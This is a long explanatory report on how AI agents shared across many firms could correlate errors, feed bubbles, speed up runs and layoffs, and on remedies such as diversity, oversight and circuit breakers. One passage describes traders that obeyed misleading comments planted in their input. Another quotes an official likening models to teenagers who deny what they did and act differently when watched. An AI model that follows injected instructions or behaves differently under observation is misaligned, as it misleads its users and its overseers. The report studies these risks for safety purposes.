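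Pausing also affects firms differently from exchanges. When an exchange stops trading for five seconds, traders can make their sales afterwards. But if a thousand firms' agents stop hiring and ordering until the outlook is clearer, their suppliers lose sales immediately and may cut back too. A cautious agent that freezes spending whenever conditions look strange would act like the trading firms that paused on their own in 2010, which removed buyers from the market.

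Share prices can fall a long way without much effect on the rest of the economy. In 1987 large US companies lost more than a fifth of their market value in a day, and output still grew. Layoffs directly cut workers' income, so a much smaller mistake shared by many employers could do more harm.

### Outages at shared AI suppliers

Many of today's automated traders use the same few AI companies, unlike those of 1987, 2007 and 2010. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) describes a registry compiled to find out how much traders depend on these companies. It covers 5,868 outages since January 2025 at 30 providers of AI and related computing services. In about 14% of the hours up to mid-October 2026, at least one of 17 AI model developers had an outage long enough to disrupt people who write software with its models.

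Wu compared these outages with trading on Ethereum, a blockchain whose public records show when an account releases a new trading program and what the program then does. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level. Two days later it was 66%, and the day after that it rose to 123%, though the rise could be due to chance. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal. The same accounts' total software releases, most of them unrelated to trading, hardly changed, so a general slowdown on Ethereum is an unlikely explanation. The result was almost the same when Wu accounted for simultaneous failures at cloud-computing companies.

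Programs that were already running kept trading. In hours with an outage, programs that exploit price differences between exchanges made 99% of their usual number of trades. They have to act within milliseconds, so they can't wait seconds for a language model's advice on each trade. But programs that seize and sell the collateral of borrowers whose loans have become too risky made only between about a fifth and a half of their usual number of sales during outages. Wu doesn't explain this shortfall. It may be a coincidence, because such sales come in bursts when prices move.

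The traders in this study therefore seem to depend on shared AI suppliers to write their programs but not to run them. An outage at a supplier would be unlikely to make the programs all stop or sell at once. A flaw in a model that many traders use to write code could be more dangerous, because it might put the same mistake into many programs. The mistake would stay in each program until its owner found and replaced the faulty code, even after the supplier had corrected the model.

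AI tools may also have increased the number of independent traders. Between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, the number of accounts exploiting price differences roughly quadrupled, and the share of those trades made by the 50 most active accounts fell from 80% to 50%. The evidence that cheaper software caused this is indirect. The newcomers would add less variety if they all asked the same model to write their programs.

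Ordinary firms may be more exposed to outages than these traders are. An agent that uses a language model for every pricing or staffing decision stops working when the model is unavailable, unless the firm can switch to another supplier. Experienced staff can sometimes take over. Wu cites a study of customer-support workers who had become faster after several months of using an AI assistant and stayed faster when it went down. A firm that had replaced its planners with AI agents would have nobody to take over.

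## Investment decisions, asset prices and bubbles

The crashes of 1987, 2007 and 2010 all involved automated selling, but investors making similar decisions can also push prices up. In a *bubble*, expectations about what others will do keep asset prices or investment above what fundamentals support. An investor may knowingly pay $100 for a share whose profits justify only $60 if they expect to sell it for $110 next month. AI agents that shared an overly optimistic forecast could start a bubble, and the high prices could then lead ordinary firms to build too much.

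### How a small shared error can hold up a price

The simulated market in *Machine Spirits* shows how this works. An asset pays 3 per period on average, and cash earns 5% interest. The asset's fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60, because 60 in cash also earns 3. But traders care about the price at which they can sell later, so the current price is

(average forecast of the next price + 3)/1.05.

If every trader forecasts 60, the price is 60. If every trader instead always expects the next price to be 1 higher than the current one, the price settles at 80, because (81 + 3)/1.05 = 80. The asset then costs a third more than it is worth, although each forecast is wrong by only 1. In the multiplier, r is about 0.95, so a shared error of 1 raises the average forecast by 21. If half the traders expected a rise of 1 and the other half a fall of 1, the price would stay at 60.

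A bubble can grow without any forecasting errors. Suppose an asset's fundamental value is 60 and everyone expects the gap between its price and that value to grow by 5% per period. A price of 80 then rises to 81 and then to 82.05, exactly as forecast. An agent's good forecasting record therefore doesn't prove that prices reflect fundamentals. But this kind of bubble needs buyers who can pay more and more, and in practice they eventually run out of money.

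### From share prices to new factories

High share prices make it cheaper for firms to invest. Suppose a company with 10 million shares needs $100 million for a factory. At $50 a share, it has to sell 2 million new shares, which leaves the existing owners with 83% of the company. At $100 a share, it sells only 1 million, and they keep 91%. Lenders may also offer larger loans when the collateral rises in price. Higher asset prices can therefore make a factory worth building even if expected demand for its products has not risen.

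Construction companies and machine makers earn more while factories are being built. If AI agents treat those earnings as evidence of a strong economy, they will raise their forecasts again. The original forecasts can look correct for years, until the factories open and need customers.

The process can then reverse. Lower forecasts reduce share prices, new shares raise less money, and lenders become more cautious. Firms cancel projects, so their suppliers lose sales. Investment may fall below its original level because the factories built during the boom leave little need for new ones.

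The damage from a burst bubble depends on who financed the boom. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that bubbles in new technologies can bring real benefits if shareholders rather than lenders finance them. A shareholder who loses half of an investment owes nobody anything, but a borrower who loses as much may default on a bank loan.

### When traders are told what an asset is worth

Ross and colleagues followed their test of correlated trading decisions with simulated markets of 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Some traders were *noise traders*, which bought and sold at random. The other traders in each market all ran on the same language model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) and received the price and a rough estimate of the true value. Ross and colleagues ran each setting five times.

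The price stayed closer to the true value as language-model traders replaced more of the noise traders, who trade at random. In markets with only language-model traders, the average gap, or *tracking error*, was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders when the price was wrong. Similar behaviour helped here because the traders all bought when the asset was too cheap. But random trading is easy to beat, and the experiment didn't compare the models with professional traders.

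In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. They used the same two Claude models and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with three runs per setting. When language models did all the trading, the tracking error rose to five to seven times its level with noise traders alone. Every order moved the price towards the true value when the agents received ordinary, mixed commentary, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so with the misleading comments.

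However, the comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower value. If the displayed value was 120, the comments implied a true value of about 92 to 96, so an agent that followed them would sell at 100. If all agents obeyed perfectly and made no further mistake, the price would still settle 20–23% too low. The experiment therefore does not separate obedience from shared misjudgement. Researchers could separate them by making the same false claim without the instruction.

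Real commentators also disagree more than these did. The comments were pessimistic, so they made prices too low. Optimistic comments might produce a bubble in the same way, but Ross and colleagues did not test them.

### Whether language models create bubbles on their own

The traders in *Machine Spirits* knew the average dividend and the interest rate, which were enough to calculate the asset's fundamental value, but they received no estimate of that value. Six traders forecast the price for 50 periods and earned more for accurate forecasts. The study counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. In the original experiment with people, five of six groups produced a bubble.

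When all six traders ran on the same model, five of the 15 models tested produced bubbles, some of which took the price close to the maximum forecast of 1,000. Three newer models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

The study suggests that bubbles form only when models can project a trend but cannot settle on the fundamental value. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, for example, formed bubbles with its reasoning switched on but not with it switched off.

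Capable models did not always keep the market stable when they traded with other models. In one market, six traders each ran on a different model. Bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six models had formed bubbles by themselves. The researchers then put either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Each began by forecasting a price of 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend.

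Gemini predicted what the other traders would predict. It earned 536 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Bubbles formed and burst faster when Gemini took part, while GPT-5 Mini made them form more slowly. A firm choosing between the two on earnings alone would pick the one that made the market less stable.

Some of the models may have memorized the original experiment, published in 2008, during training. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes mentioned the price equation, although nobody had given it to the traders. Memorization could partly explain why the newer models stayed near 60, but OpenAI's o3 also recognized the experiment and still produced a bubble in every run.

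*Dissecting AI Trading* used a different market, with 20 traders and a share worth 14, and found that language models extrapolate past returns. When the latest return was 10 percentage points higher, the traders' forecasts rose by about 1.2 points for the current period's return and about 6 points for the return over ten periods. This matters for ordinary firms because a decision to build a factory depends on long-term forecasts.

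The mispricing varied greatly between models. Prices typically differed from the true value by about 10.7 in markets running on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but by about 0.2 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. An update from one supplier could therefore make many firms' agents behave differently at once, for better or worse.

When the price was above 14, the traders were more likely to write in their reasoning that the share was overpriced and that they planned to sell it to someone else later. Instructions to follow trends made bubbles larger, and instructions to focus on fundamentals made them smaller.

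Comparisons of language models with people have given mixed results, which seem to depend on the model and the rules of the market. According to *Machine Spirits*, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that older models formed fewer bubbles than people do. But *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language models reached the competitive price less reliably than markets of people.

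There is still little evidence from real trading. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents, all running on the same model, that traded their users' money for 21 days in early 2026. They traded 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that usually start as internet jokes and have hardly any fundamentals, so the agents' trades are weak evidence of how agents would value a company. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to live agent trading.

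### Why investors might all leave at once

A bubble ends when enough investors try to sell. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model this moment as a choice between staying and running. The market can survive if up to a share θ of investors run. An investor who runs earns 0. An investor who stays pays a cost c for holding the investment and gains b if the share who run is below θ. If more run, there is a crisis and the investor who stayed loses c.

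As in the global games described earlier, each investor has a slightly different private estimate of θ. An investor at the tipping point considers every share of runners equally likely, so the chance that the share is below θ is θ. Staying then earns bθ − c on average, which is zero when θ = c/b. With b = 4 and c = 1, for example, the market collapses if it cannot survive the exit of 25% of its investors.

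AI agents that estimate θ more precisely act more uniformly on either side of the tipping point, but they do not move it. Fewer investors leave a sound market needlessly, and almost all leave a weak one.

Common data can do more harm. If agents rely heavily on the same public information, several equilibria can become possible again, as they can when firms share a forecast. Investors may then abandon a market that would otherwise have survived.

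The third change is speed. Suppose AI agents always manage to get out when they run, while people succeed only with probability p. If μ is the share of investors that are AI agents, the tipping point is

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ].

With c/b at 25% and p at 50%, the tipping point is 12.5% without AI agents, about 19% when they make up half of investors and 25% when they make up all of them. A market that can survive the exit of 15% of its investors would be safe without AI agents but not in the other two cases. Investors who can leave quickly do more damage to those who remain, which gives everyone a stronger reason to leave.

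Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the urge to act before others makes this worse, because the first sellers get the best prices and the last may go bankrupt. The formula does not capture this race, since all investors in it decide at the same time. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect agents to be least reliable in a crisis, because each crisis differs from those in the training data. They predict that AI will make markets calmer on ordinary days but make extreme events worse.

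This prediction is theoretical, but its second half has some experimental support. In simulations from *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), language-model traders deepened a fall in prices that had started elsewhere.

Ordinary firms can't pull out of their investments this way, because a half-built factory is hard to sell. But they can cancel projects they haven't started, and their lenders can refuse to renew loans. If the lenders' agents all use the same data, a firm could lose its financing as suddenly as a fund loses its investors.

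### When every firm leaves its strategy to AI

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a theoretical study in the journal *Strategy Science*, examines an industry in which each firm lets its own AI agent choose its strategy. The agent forecasts the results of a huge number of business models, such as selling at the lowest price or specializing in high quality, and chooses the one it expects to be most valuable. It learns from what happens, but never finds out how the options it rejected would have turned out.

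The study proves that such an industry eventually reaches a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which every agent forecasts the results of its firm's actual choices almost perfectly, and every choice is the best one according to the agent's forecasts. Forecasts about untried options can still be wrong. Suppose a retailer earns $10 million a year from its shops. Its agent believes that selling online instead would earn $5 million, but it would really earn $20 million. The firm never tries selling online, so the agent never learns of its mistake.

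The retailer would gain by acting alone, unlike a firm in a coordination failure, but its agent doesn't know that. Firms can miss profitable investments in this way even if their agents make different mistakes. If the agents made similar mistakes, a whole industry could overlook the same investment while its forecasts of existing business looked excellent.

Managers could start a new round of experiments by giving the agent a business model missing from its catalogue. But an industry in a self-confirming equilibrium can be very profitable, and managers earning high profits have little reason to disturb it.

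The study generously assumes that each AI agent starts with a large set of theories, at least one of which correctly describes what the firm will experience, and that the agent learns from repeated feedback. An agent that sets prices gets feedback every day, while one that plans factories may wait years. The result therefore offers some reassurance that agents would correct excessive optimism in frequent decisions, but much less that they would do so before a wave of large, rare investments had gone wrong. The study contains no data, and its authors knew of no AI system that sets a firm's whole strategy.

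### When rivals' investments help or hurt one another

Whether firms' reactions enlarge an investment boom depends partly on whether the firms serve the same customers. Suppose ten rivals are each considering a new factory, and each factory would earn $60 million minus $10 million for every new factory built, including itself. Five factories would earn $10 million each. A sixth would reduce everyone's earnings to zero, so no firm has a reason to build it. The investments are strategic substitutes, because each new factory makes the next one less attractive.

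Now suppose all ten firms' agents overestimate a factory's earnings by $20 million. If the firms know how many rivals are building, they stop at seven, because they expect an eighth factory to earn nothing. Overcapacity therefore limits the damage from the shared mistake, but each of the seven still loses $10 million.

That limit works only if firms can predict what their rivals will do. If each agent forecasts demand perfectly but assumes that only four other firms will build, it expects a profit of $10 million. All ten firms then build, and each loses $40 million. Copies of one model could easily make this mistake, like the agents that all sent their jobs to the same server. Firms have some protection because they often announce large projects in advance and can stop building when rivals announce too many.

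Investments in different industries are more often complements. A battery factory is worth more if carmakers build electric-car factories, and vice versa. When firms are optimistic together, their investments can therefore create some of the demand they expect, as Murphy and colleagues argued about nineteenth-century entrepreneurs.

But complementary investments still need final customers. If too few drivers want electric cars, the battery factory and the car factory both fail. Until they fail, each company along the supply chain gets strong orders from the next, so an agent that relies on order data may miss the weak final demand.

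### The current boom in spending on AI

The boom in AI investment combines both kinds of link. Chipmakers and data centre builders support each other's investments, while AI companies compete for many of the same customers. The ECB warns that AI-related firms' share prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations, and that these firms are taking on more debt.

It also warns that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to judge. For example, if a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion even though no outside customer has bought anything.

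The ECB counts more than $4 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear on large technology companies' books, according to Lichtenberg's *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB thinks financing problems or cheaper AI models could disappoint investors, and adds that the growing use of debt could spread their losses beyond the stock market. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reports a further concern about how heavily markets depend on a few US technology firms. The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee has also flagged the risk of an AI bubble, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026).

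If this boom is a bubble, it is a bubble in AI, which is different from a bubble caused by AI agents. Executives, directors and investors largely direct the spending, and the ECB's explanation would make sense even if no firm used an agent. People have created many investment booms before, including the internet boom that ended in 2000. A crash in AI shares would therefore not show that firms' agents had made the same mistake. Better evidence would be that firms that let agents make investment decisions had invested much more than similar firms that did not, and that the agents' forecasts had been wrong in the same direction.

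AI agents could still add to a boom that people started. EconoTimes reports that the ECB found asset managers increasingly use AI to manage portfolios. If their agents extrapolate past returns, as the traders in *Dissecting AI Trading* did, they will buy more AI shares after prices rise, making it cheaper for AI companies to raise money. They could also sell together after prices fall, even if people had made every decision to build the data centres.

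## Whether diversity or oversight would reduce the risk

If copies of one AI model can lead many firms into the same mistake, firms could use different models, or managers or regulators could try to catch the mistake before it spreads. How much either remedy would help depends on what the firms have in common and how quickly they act.

### Four ways in which firms can differ

Firms can buy AI from different suppliers, use different models, give those models different data and goals, or act on the results by different rules and at different times.

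Using several suppliers limits the damage when one of them has an outage or releases a faulty update. It helps less with mistakes that most models share. In the trading test by Ross and colleagues, having the same provider made no significant difference to how alike two models were.

Mixing language models from different families reduces shared errors only modestly. The ECB notes that language models are less prone to runs than Q-learning agents, so mixing different types of AI would be a bigger change. A mixture would be less likely to fail all at once, but its Q-learning agents could still take part in a run.

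Varying the data that agents use may reduce the risk more than varying their suppliers. Kohli's formula for the correlation between agents gives a rough comparison, if it also holds for forecasting errors. For a thousand firms, the example assumes that each agent has a typical error of 10%, that business spending is as concentrated among suppliers as it is now, and that the correlation between different models is 0.26. If 40% of the variation in forecasts comes from each firm's own circumstances, the error in the firms' average forecast is about 5.3%. That error falls to 4.0% if no two firms share a supplier. It falls to 3.1% if suppliers stay as concentrated as they are now but 80% of the variation comes from firms' own circumstances. An agent that relies mainly on its firm's own orders therefore adds useful variety.

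If firms that receive the same forecast act on it differently, collapses become less common but small mistakes become more common. Suppose every firm in the hiring example cuts jobs when its agent predicts a fall in sales of more than 10%. A mistaken forecast of an 11% fall then makes all thousand firms cut. If the firms' trigger points are instead spread evenly between 0 and 20%, 550 firms cut and 450 keep hiring, just enough to stay above the threshold of 3/7. But a mistaken forecast of a 6% fall now leads 300 firms to cut, when none would have done so under the shared 10% rule.

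Having firms review their plans at different times also helps against brief mistakes, as the staffing example showed. But if each firm reviews its plans once a year, different dates don't help against a mistake that lasts all year.

### Why firms choose the popular model anyway

Suppose a thousand firms can use either of two forecasting models. The popular model has a typical error of 10% and its rival 11%, their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and all users of a model receive the same forecast. If all the firms use the popular model, the typical error of their average forecast is 10%. If half of them switch to the rival, it falls to about 8.3%, even though the firms that switched now have worse forecasts.

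But no firm has a reason to switch alone. A firm that switches raises its own typical error from 10% to 11% and lowers the average error only from 10% to 9.993%. As with a demand externality, other firms get almost all of the benefit.

Using a variety of models stops being worthwhile if the alternatives are bad enough. In this example, an even split between the models would do more harm than good if the rival model's typical error were above about 15%. A government could pay firms to use less common models, but it would have to know how alike the models' errors were, and suppliers might sell one model under several names.

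Firms can also lose useful coordination, which made shared agents more profitable in the hiring game as long as slumps were short.

Replacing AI advice with human judgement to add variety could also backfire, because people copy one another, often more than the language models Hansen and Lee tested did.

### A simulation of automated investment advice

Kohli tested several kinds of variety in a simulation of wealth management, where AI agents invest for many clients. The market has 20 stocks, whose underlying returns come from real data on 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. In the main version, the agents manage 5% of the market.

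Each agent forms a view of every share by combining an opinion common to all models, an interpretation specific to the agent's provider, the client's circumstances and recent returns. The agent adjusts the client's mix of shares when the two talk, which happens more often after large market moves.

A separate risk check runs every day for every client. Half of the agents aim to keep the portfolio's volatility below a target. For example, a client who normally holds 60% in shares has a target of 12% a year. If measured volatility rises to 16%, the agent cuts the client's shares by a quarter. Some agents also halve a client's shares after the portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak. The agents' sales push prices down, and this pressure fades by about 5% a day as buyers arrive.

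Kohli measured extreme selling by calculating how far the agents' own trades pushed the whole market down over five days, then taking the fall that was exceeded only 1% of the time. Without remedies, that fall was roughly 1.4–2%, depending on the set of runs. Kohli then tested each remedy with the same clients, opinions and underlying returns as the original version, so that chance differences between runs would not obscure its effect.

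| Remedy | Change in extreme selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant provider | +0.2% |
| Much more weight on each client's circumstances | +6% |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Limit on the agents' trading after heavy selling or buying | −35% |
| Different risk rules for different clients | −52% |
| Spread trades, trading limit and different rules together | −63% |

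The result for ten providers has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so it is indistinguishable from no effect. The combined package left clients no measurably worse off. Its trading limit applied on fewer than 1% of days, compared with about 15% when Kohli used the limit alone. The package also reduced extreme selling by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions.

The agents' views made little difference because they mostly led the agents to move money from one share to another. If every agent comes to prefer a chipmaker to an oil company, they buy one and sell the other, and the market as a whole hardly moves. The risk rules, by contrast, make agents reduce their holdings of all shares at once. Spreading clients across ten providers varies which shares the agents prefer, but the agents all still follow the same rules for when to sell.

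The best remedy also depended on the rule the agents followed. When all agents had a volatility target, giving them different targets and settings reduced extreme selling by 65%, and spreading trades reduced it by 19%. When all agents sold after a large loss, spreading trades reduced extreme selling by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients' portfolios already differed, so they reached the loss limit at different times.

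Kohli then replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 crash, when the shares fell by about 40%, the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points without the package and 2.5 with it. They made the 2008 fall slightly smaller because they sold early and started buying again before prices reached their lowest point.

Kohli's agents follow formulas and do not run on language models. The simulation represents other investors only through how prices respond to trades, so they cannot anticipate the agents' sales and either wait to buy at lower prices or sell first and push prices down further.

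### Why hiring and pricing may be different

In another test, Kohli made the agents' views falsely pessimistic for five days. When the mistake affected only one provider, the agents pushed the market down by 1.05% if that provider had about 80% of clients, 0.67% if it had 40%, and 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. When the mistake affected every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% no matter how the clients were divided.

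This test more closely resembles the risk in hiring. An agent that sells one share usually buys another, but a firm that cuts jobs because of a gloomy sales forecast doesn't cause another firm to hire. So when many agents are pessimistic about sales, the effects don't cancel out across firms the way they do when agents hold the same opinion of individual shares.

Supplier diversity could help more in the hiring game than in Kohli's market, because a slump in the game lasts only if enough firms cut jobs. Suppose the thousand firms are divided among four suppliers according to the suppliers' shares of business spending, which are 40%, 27%, 21% and 12%. If only the largest supplier's model wrongly predicts a slump, 400 firms cut jobs. The other 600 are enough to make hiring worthwhile, so the 400 soon reverse their cuts. If that supplier had 80% of the firms, 800 would cut jobs and the slump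 would sustain itself. But even with four suppliers, a mistake shared by the largest two would lead 670 firms to cut jobs, also enough for a lasting slump.

The remedies that worked best in the simulation are harder to apply to ordinary firms. Spreading out trades saves investors money, because a large order moves the price against them. But a firm that spreads a justified layoff over five months has to pay wages for work it doesn't need, and a shop that lowers its prices slowly may lose customers to rivals that lower theirs at once.

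An investment platform can give its clients different rules, but ordinary firms set their own, and competitors that agreed on when to change prices could break competition law. A vendor of planning software could instead vary its default settings, for example by having some customers' agents review staffing early in the month and others later. It could do this without sharing customers' private data, a practice that RealPage's settlement restricts.

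### Whether a human reviewer adds independence

Oversight can catch mistakes that diversity among AI agents fails to prevent. The main oversight tools differ in what they must detect and how quickly they must detect it.

| Tool | What it must detect | When it must work |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A bad recommendation at one firm | Before the firm acts |
| Test of correlation across models | Mistakes that different agents share | Before many firms adopt a model |
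| Joint stress test | Agents' reactions to one another | Before a crisis |
| Incident reporting | The same fault at several firms | Before most firms have acted on it |
| Circuit breaker | An unusually large move | Within seconds in trading, or weeks in hiring |

Human approval is already common in finance. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on a survey of British financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October. Among firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that stayed under human control, 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy.

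But a reviewer makes a firm's decisions more independent only by departing from the agent's advice. For example, a thousand firms might all receive the same AI forecast, which is 10% too low, while each firm's manager has a separate forecast with an independent error of about 10%. If each manager gives the two forecasts equal weight, the managers' own errors nearly cancel out across firms, and the average forecast is about 5% too low, compared with 10% if they all accept the AI forecast.

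A manager who has read the AI's forecast may find it hard to form a separate one. If managers shift their forecasts 60% of the way towards the AI's and then give the two equal weight, the average error is about 8%. Firms could keep the forecasts more independent by asking managers to write theirs down before seeing the AI's. This takes time, and it works only if the firm still employs people who can forecast well.

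Another problem with having managers approve or reject recommendations is that rejecting a bad one can leave a firm worse off. Suppose agents at all thousand firms in the hiring example wrongly recommend cutting jobs, and 30% of managers see the mistake and hire anyway. Those 300 firms then earn 4.4 each, while the others earn 5.3. The managers who were right about the fundamentals do worse, so they may approve the cut next time. Their judgement pays off only if at least 3/7 of all firms hire. But nearly all managers may accept the recommendation if they read the same persuasive explanation from the same model.

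Managers can't review everything either. According to Seers (2026), Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that relying on a person to check every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic". The problem is clearest in payments and trading, where an agent can act thousands of times a day. Decisions about layoffs and new factories are rarer and slower, so a firm can have somebody examine each one properly.

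### Testing many agents together

Measuring how similar agents' mistakes are requires a large sample of business questions with known answers. If two agents' mistakes have a measured correlation of 0.3 across 64 independent questions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.51. With a thousand questions, that range narrows to about 0.24 to 0.36.

Finding suitable questions is harder. A model may have learned the outcome of any past event during training, so a fair test of forecasting needs events that haven't happened yet. A tester could ask the agents to forecast next quarter's sales at a thousand firms and check the forecasts in three months. But the firms would all have experienced the same economy, so the test would show how the agents handled only one set of national conditions. Testing them in 20 quarters would take five years, by which time most firms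 would be using newer models.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In a June speech reported by the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 in *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, who deny things they have done and change their behaviour when someone is watching.

An authority could instead measure what agents do. Kohli built an index from the size of the agents' combined trades, how strongly prices respond to trades, and how strongly the agents respond to prices. In simulated markets with widely varied settings, the index explained 56% of the differences in later extreme selling, while the concentration of AI providers explained none. An authority that counted only AI providers could therefore miss the danger in markets like these.

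The index needs only the total of all clients' trades, and platforms could compute this together without revealing any one client's trades. Payroll companies might be able to do something similar for employment by adding up their customers' planned staffing changes and publishing only the total. This would show a sudden cutback across many firms before official statistics did, but not whether the firms were making a mistake or responding correctly to bad news.

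A *joint stress test* goes further, because it can measure how agents react to one another. The tester gives many firms' agents the same imaginary bad news, adds up their responses, tells them the total, and lets them respond again. If the agents cut orders by 2% in the first round and another 1% in the second, the complementarity strength r is about 0.5 and the total cut would eventually reach 4%. If the second cut is 1.8%, r is 0.9 and the total would reach 20%. A test with only one round would miss this difference, because the first cut is 2% in both cases.

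Central banks have begun this kind of work for financial markets. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes how the Bank uses scenario analysis and simulations to study herding. Business Quarter reports that Project Logos, which the Bank runs with the Bank for International Settlements, puts AI portfolio managers into simulated markets. A similar test for hiring would need retailers, manufacturers and other firms that no financial supervisor oversees to cooperate. An AI company could run a limited version with copies of its own agents, but it would also need its competitors' agents to learn how the whole economy might react.

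### Incident reports and emergency stops

Incident reporting works best for faults that persist. If 50 firms report within a week that their agents have ordered far too little stock since the same model was updated, the model's supplier can warn its other customers before their agents make the same mistake. But firms report only the errors they notice, and they won't notice an error in a forecast that came true because firms acted on it.

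A circuit breaker limits the size of an action, so it can work without checking whether the forecast behind the action is right. Firms could set their own. Suppose an agent with a wrong forecast tries to cut orders by 10%, but the firm limits cuts to 2% a month unless its directors approve more. If the agent corrects its forecast after two months, the firm will have cut orders by 4% instead of 10%. The limit would slow a necessary cut just as much, so it suits firms that can survive a few months of excess stock.

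Such a limit is also safer than a complete freeze on hiring and orders, which would take customers away from other firms.

### What central banks have put in place and proposed

Most existing rules apply to firms individually. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England refers Parliament's Treasury Committee to its 2023 principles for banks, which set out how it expects them to test, validate and monitor the models they use, including AI. The principles do not require banks to check whether their models make the same mistakes as other banks' models. Yet the Bank recognizes in its 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* that firms' collective behaviour can cause instability even where each firm manages its own risks well.

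Stock exchanges also have circuit breakers, but most other measures under discussion are still ideas. In *Agents of change*, her June speech at the ECB's annual forum, Breeden (2026) called for central banks to adapt quickly. She warned that agents trained in similar ways on similar data could "amplify volatility in stress", according to *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026).

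Seers reports that the Bank is considering new circuit breakers or "kill switches" to limit or stop trading across a market, and arrangements for one bank to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. Central Banking's *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks* reports that Breeden also wanted supervisors to run stress tests of disruptions at several firms at once. Her most immediate concern in that article was cyber attacks, not shared forecasts.

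The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for the stability of the British financial system, returned to the subject in November. Business Quarter reports that the committee thinks agents still have a limited role in the most important financial functions, and wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. The committee noted that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments even if each agent worked as intended. The Bank also contributed to the Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, which cover areas such as testing and incident management. The board is an international body of financial authorities and cannot make the practices law.

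In the United States, Barr gave a similar warning in a speech on 16 November. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he feared traders using a few models trained on overlapping data could respond similarly to news. A shared flaw or manipulated data could then disrupt whole markets. He added that firms did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously.

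Barr also worried that customers' agents could move deposits out of a struggling bank before the bank or its regulators could respond. He suggested safeguards including checks that a customer has agreed to a specific action, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on rules and values, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026). These are proposals, not Federal Reserve rules. The consent checks would stop agents acting without permission, but they wouldn't help if thousands of customers had each approved the same withdrawal.

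The ECB's warnings in November focused more on AI's financing and reliance on a few suppliers than on agents' shared forecasts. EconoTimes reports that ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić said investors might withdraw money from funds if expectations about AI changed. The funds would then have to sell assets, which would lower prices further.

These measures and warnings all concern the financial system. A supervisor can require a bank to explain its models, but no such supervisor oversees a restaurant chain that lets an agent plan its staffing. If agents led many ordinary firms to cut jobs at the same time, governments and central banks would probably have to respond after demand had already started to fall.

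### Offsetting a shared cutback

Unemployment benefits respond fastest because they need no new decision and no forecast. In the earlier example, where firms cut payrolls by 2% whenever sales fall by 1%, an initial cut grows to 2.5 times its original size. If benefits replace half of the lost wages and workers spend them as they would their pay, the cut grows to only about 1.4 times its size.

However, some workers don't qualify for unemployment benefits, payments may take weeks to arrive, and most US states normally stop them after 26 weeks or less. Benefits also don't help when firms order fewer machines without laying anyone off.

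A central bank can lower interest rates within a day, but lower rates usually take a year or more to have their full effect on spending. If agents correct a mistaken forecast after a month, most of the extra spending will arrive when the economy no longer needs it. If the mistake has moved firms to a worse equilibrium, the extra spending will still help, but by then firms may have lost many experienced staff.

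Low interest rates limit what a central bank can do. A central bank that needs to cut rates by four percentage points from 1.5% can make less than half of that cut before reaching zero. The Federal Reserve held its main rate close to zero from December 2008 to December 2015. Central banks can also buy bonds or promise to keep rates low, but their effects are less certain.

Public spending can replace lost sales directly, even when interest rates are at zero. But legislatures may take months to approve it, and construction projects take even longer. Payments to households are quicker, although some people will save the money.

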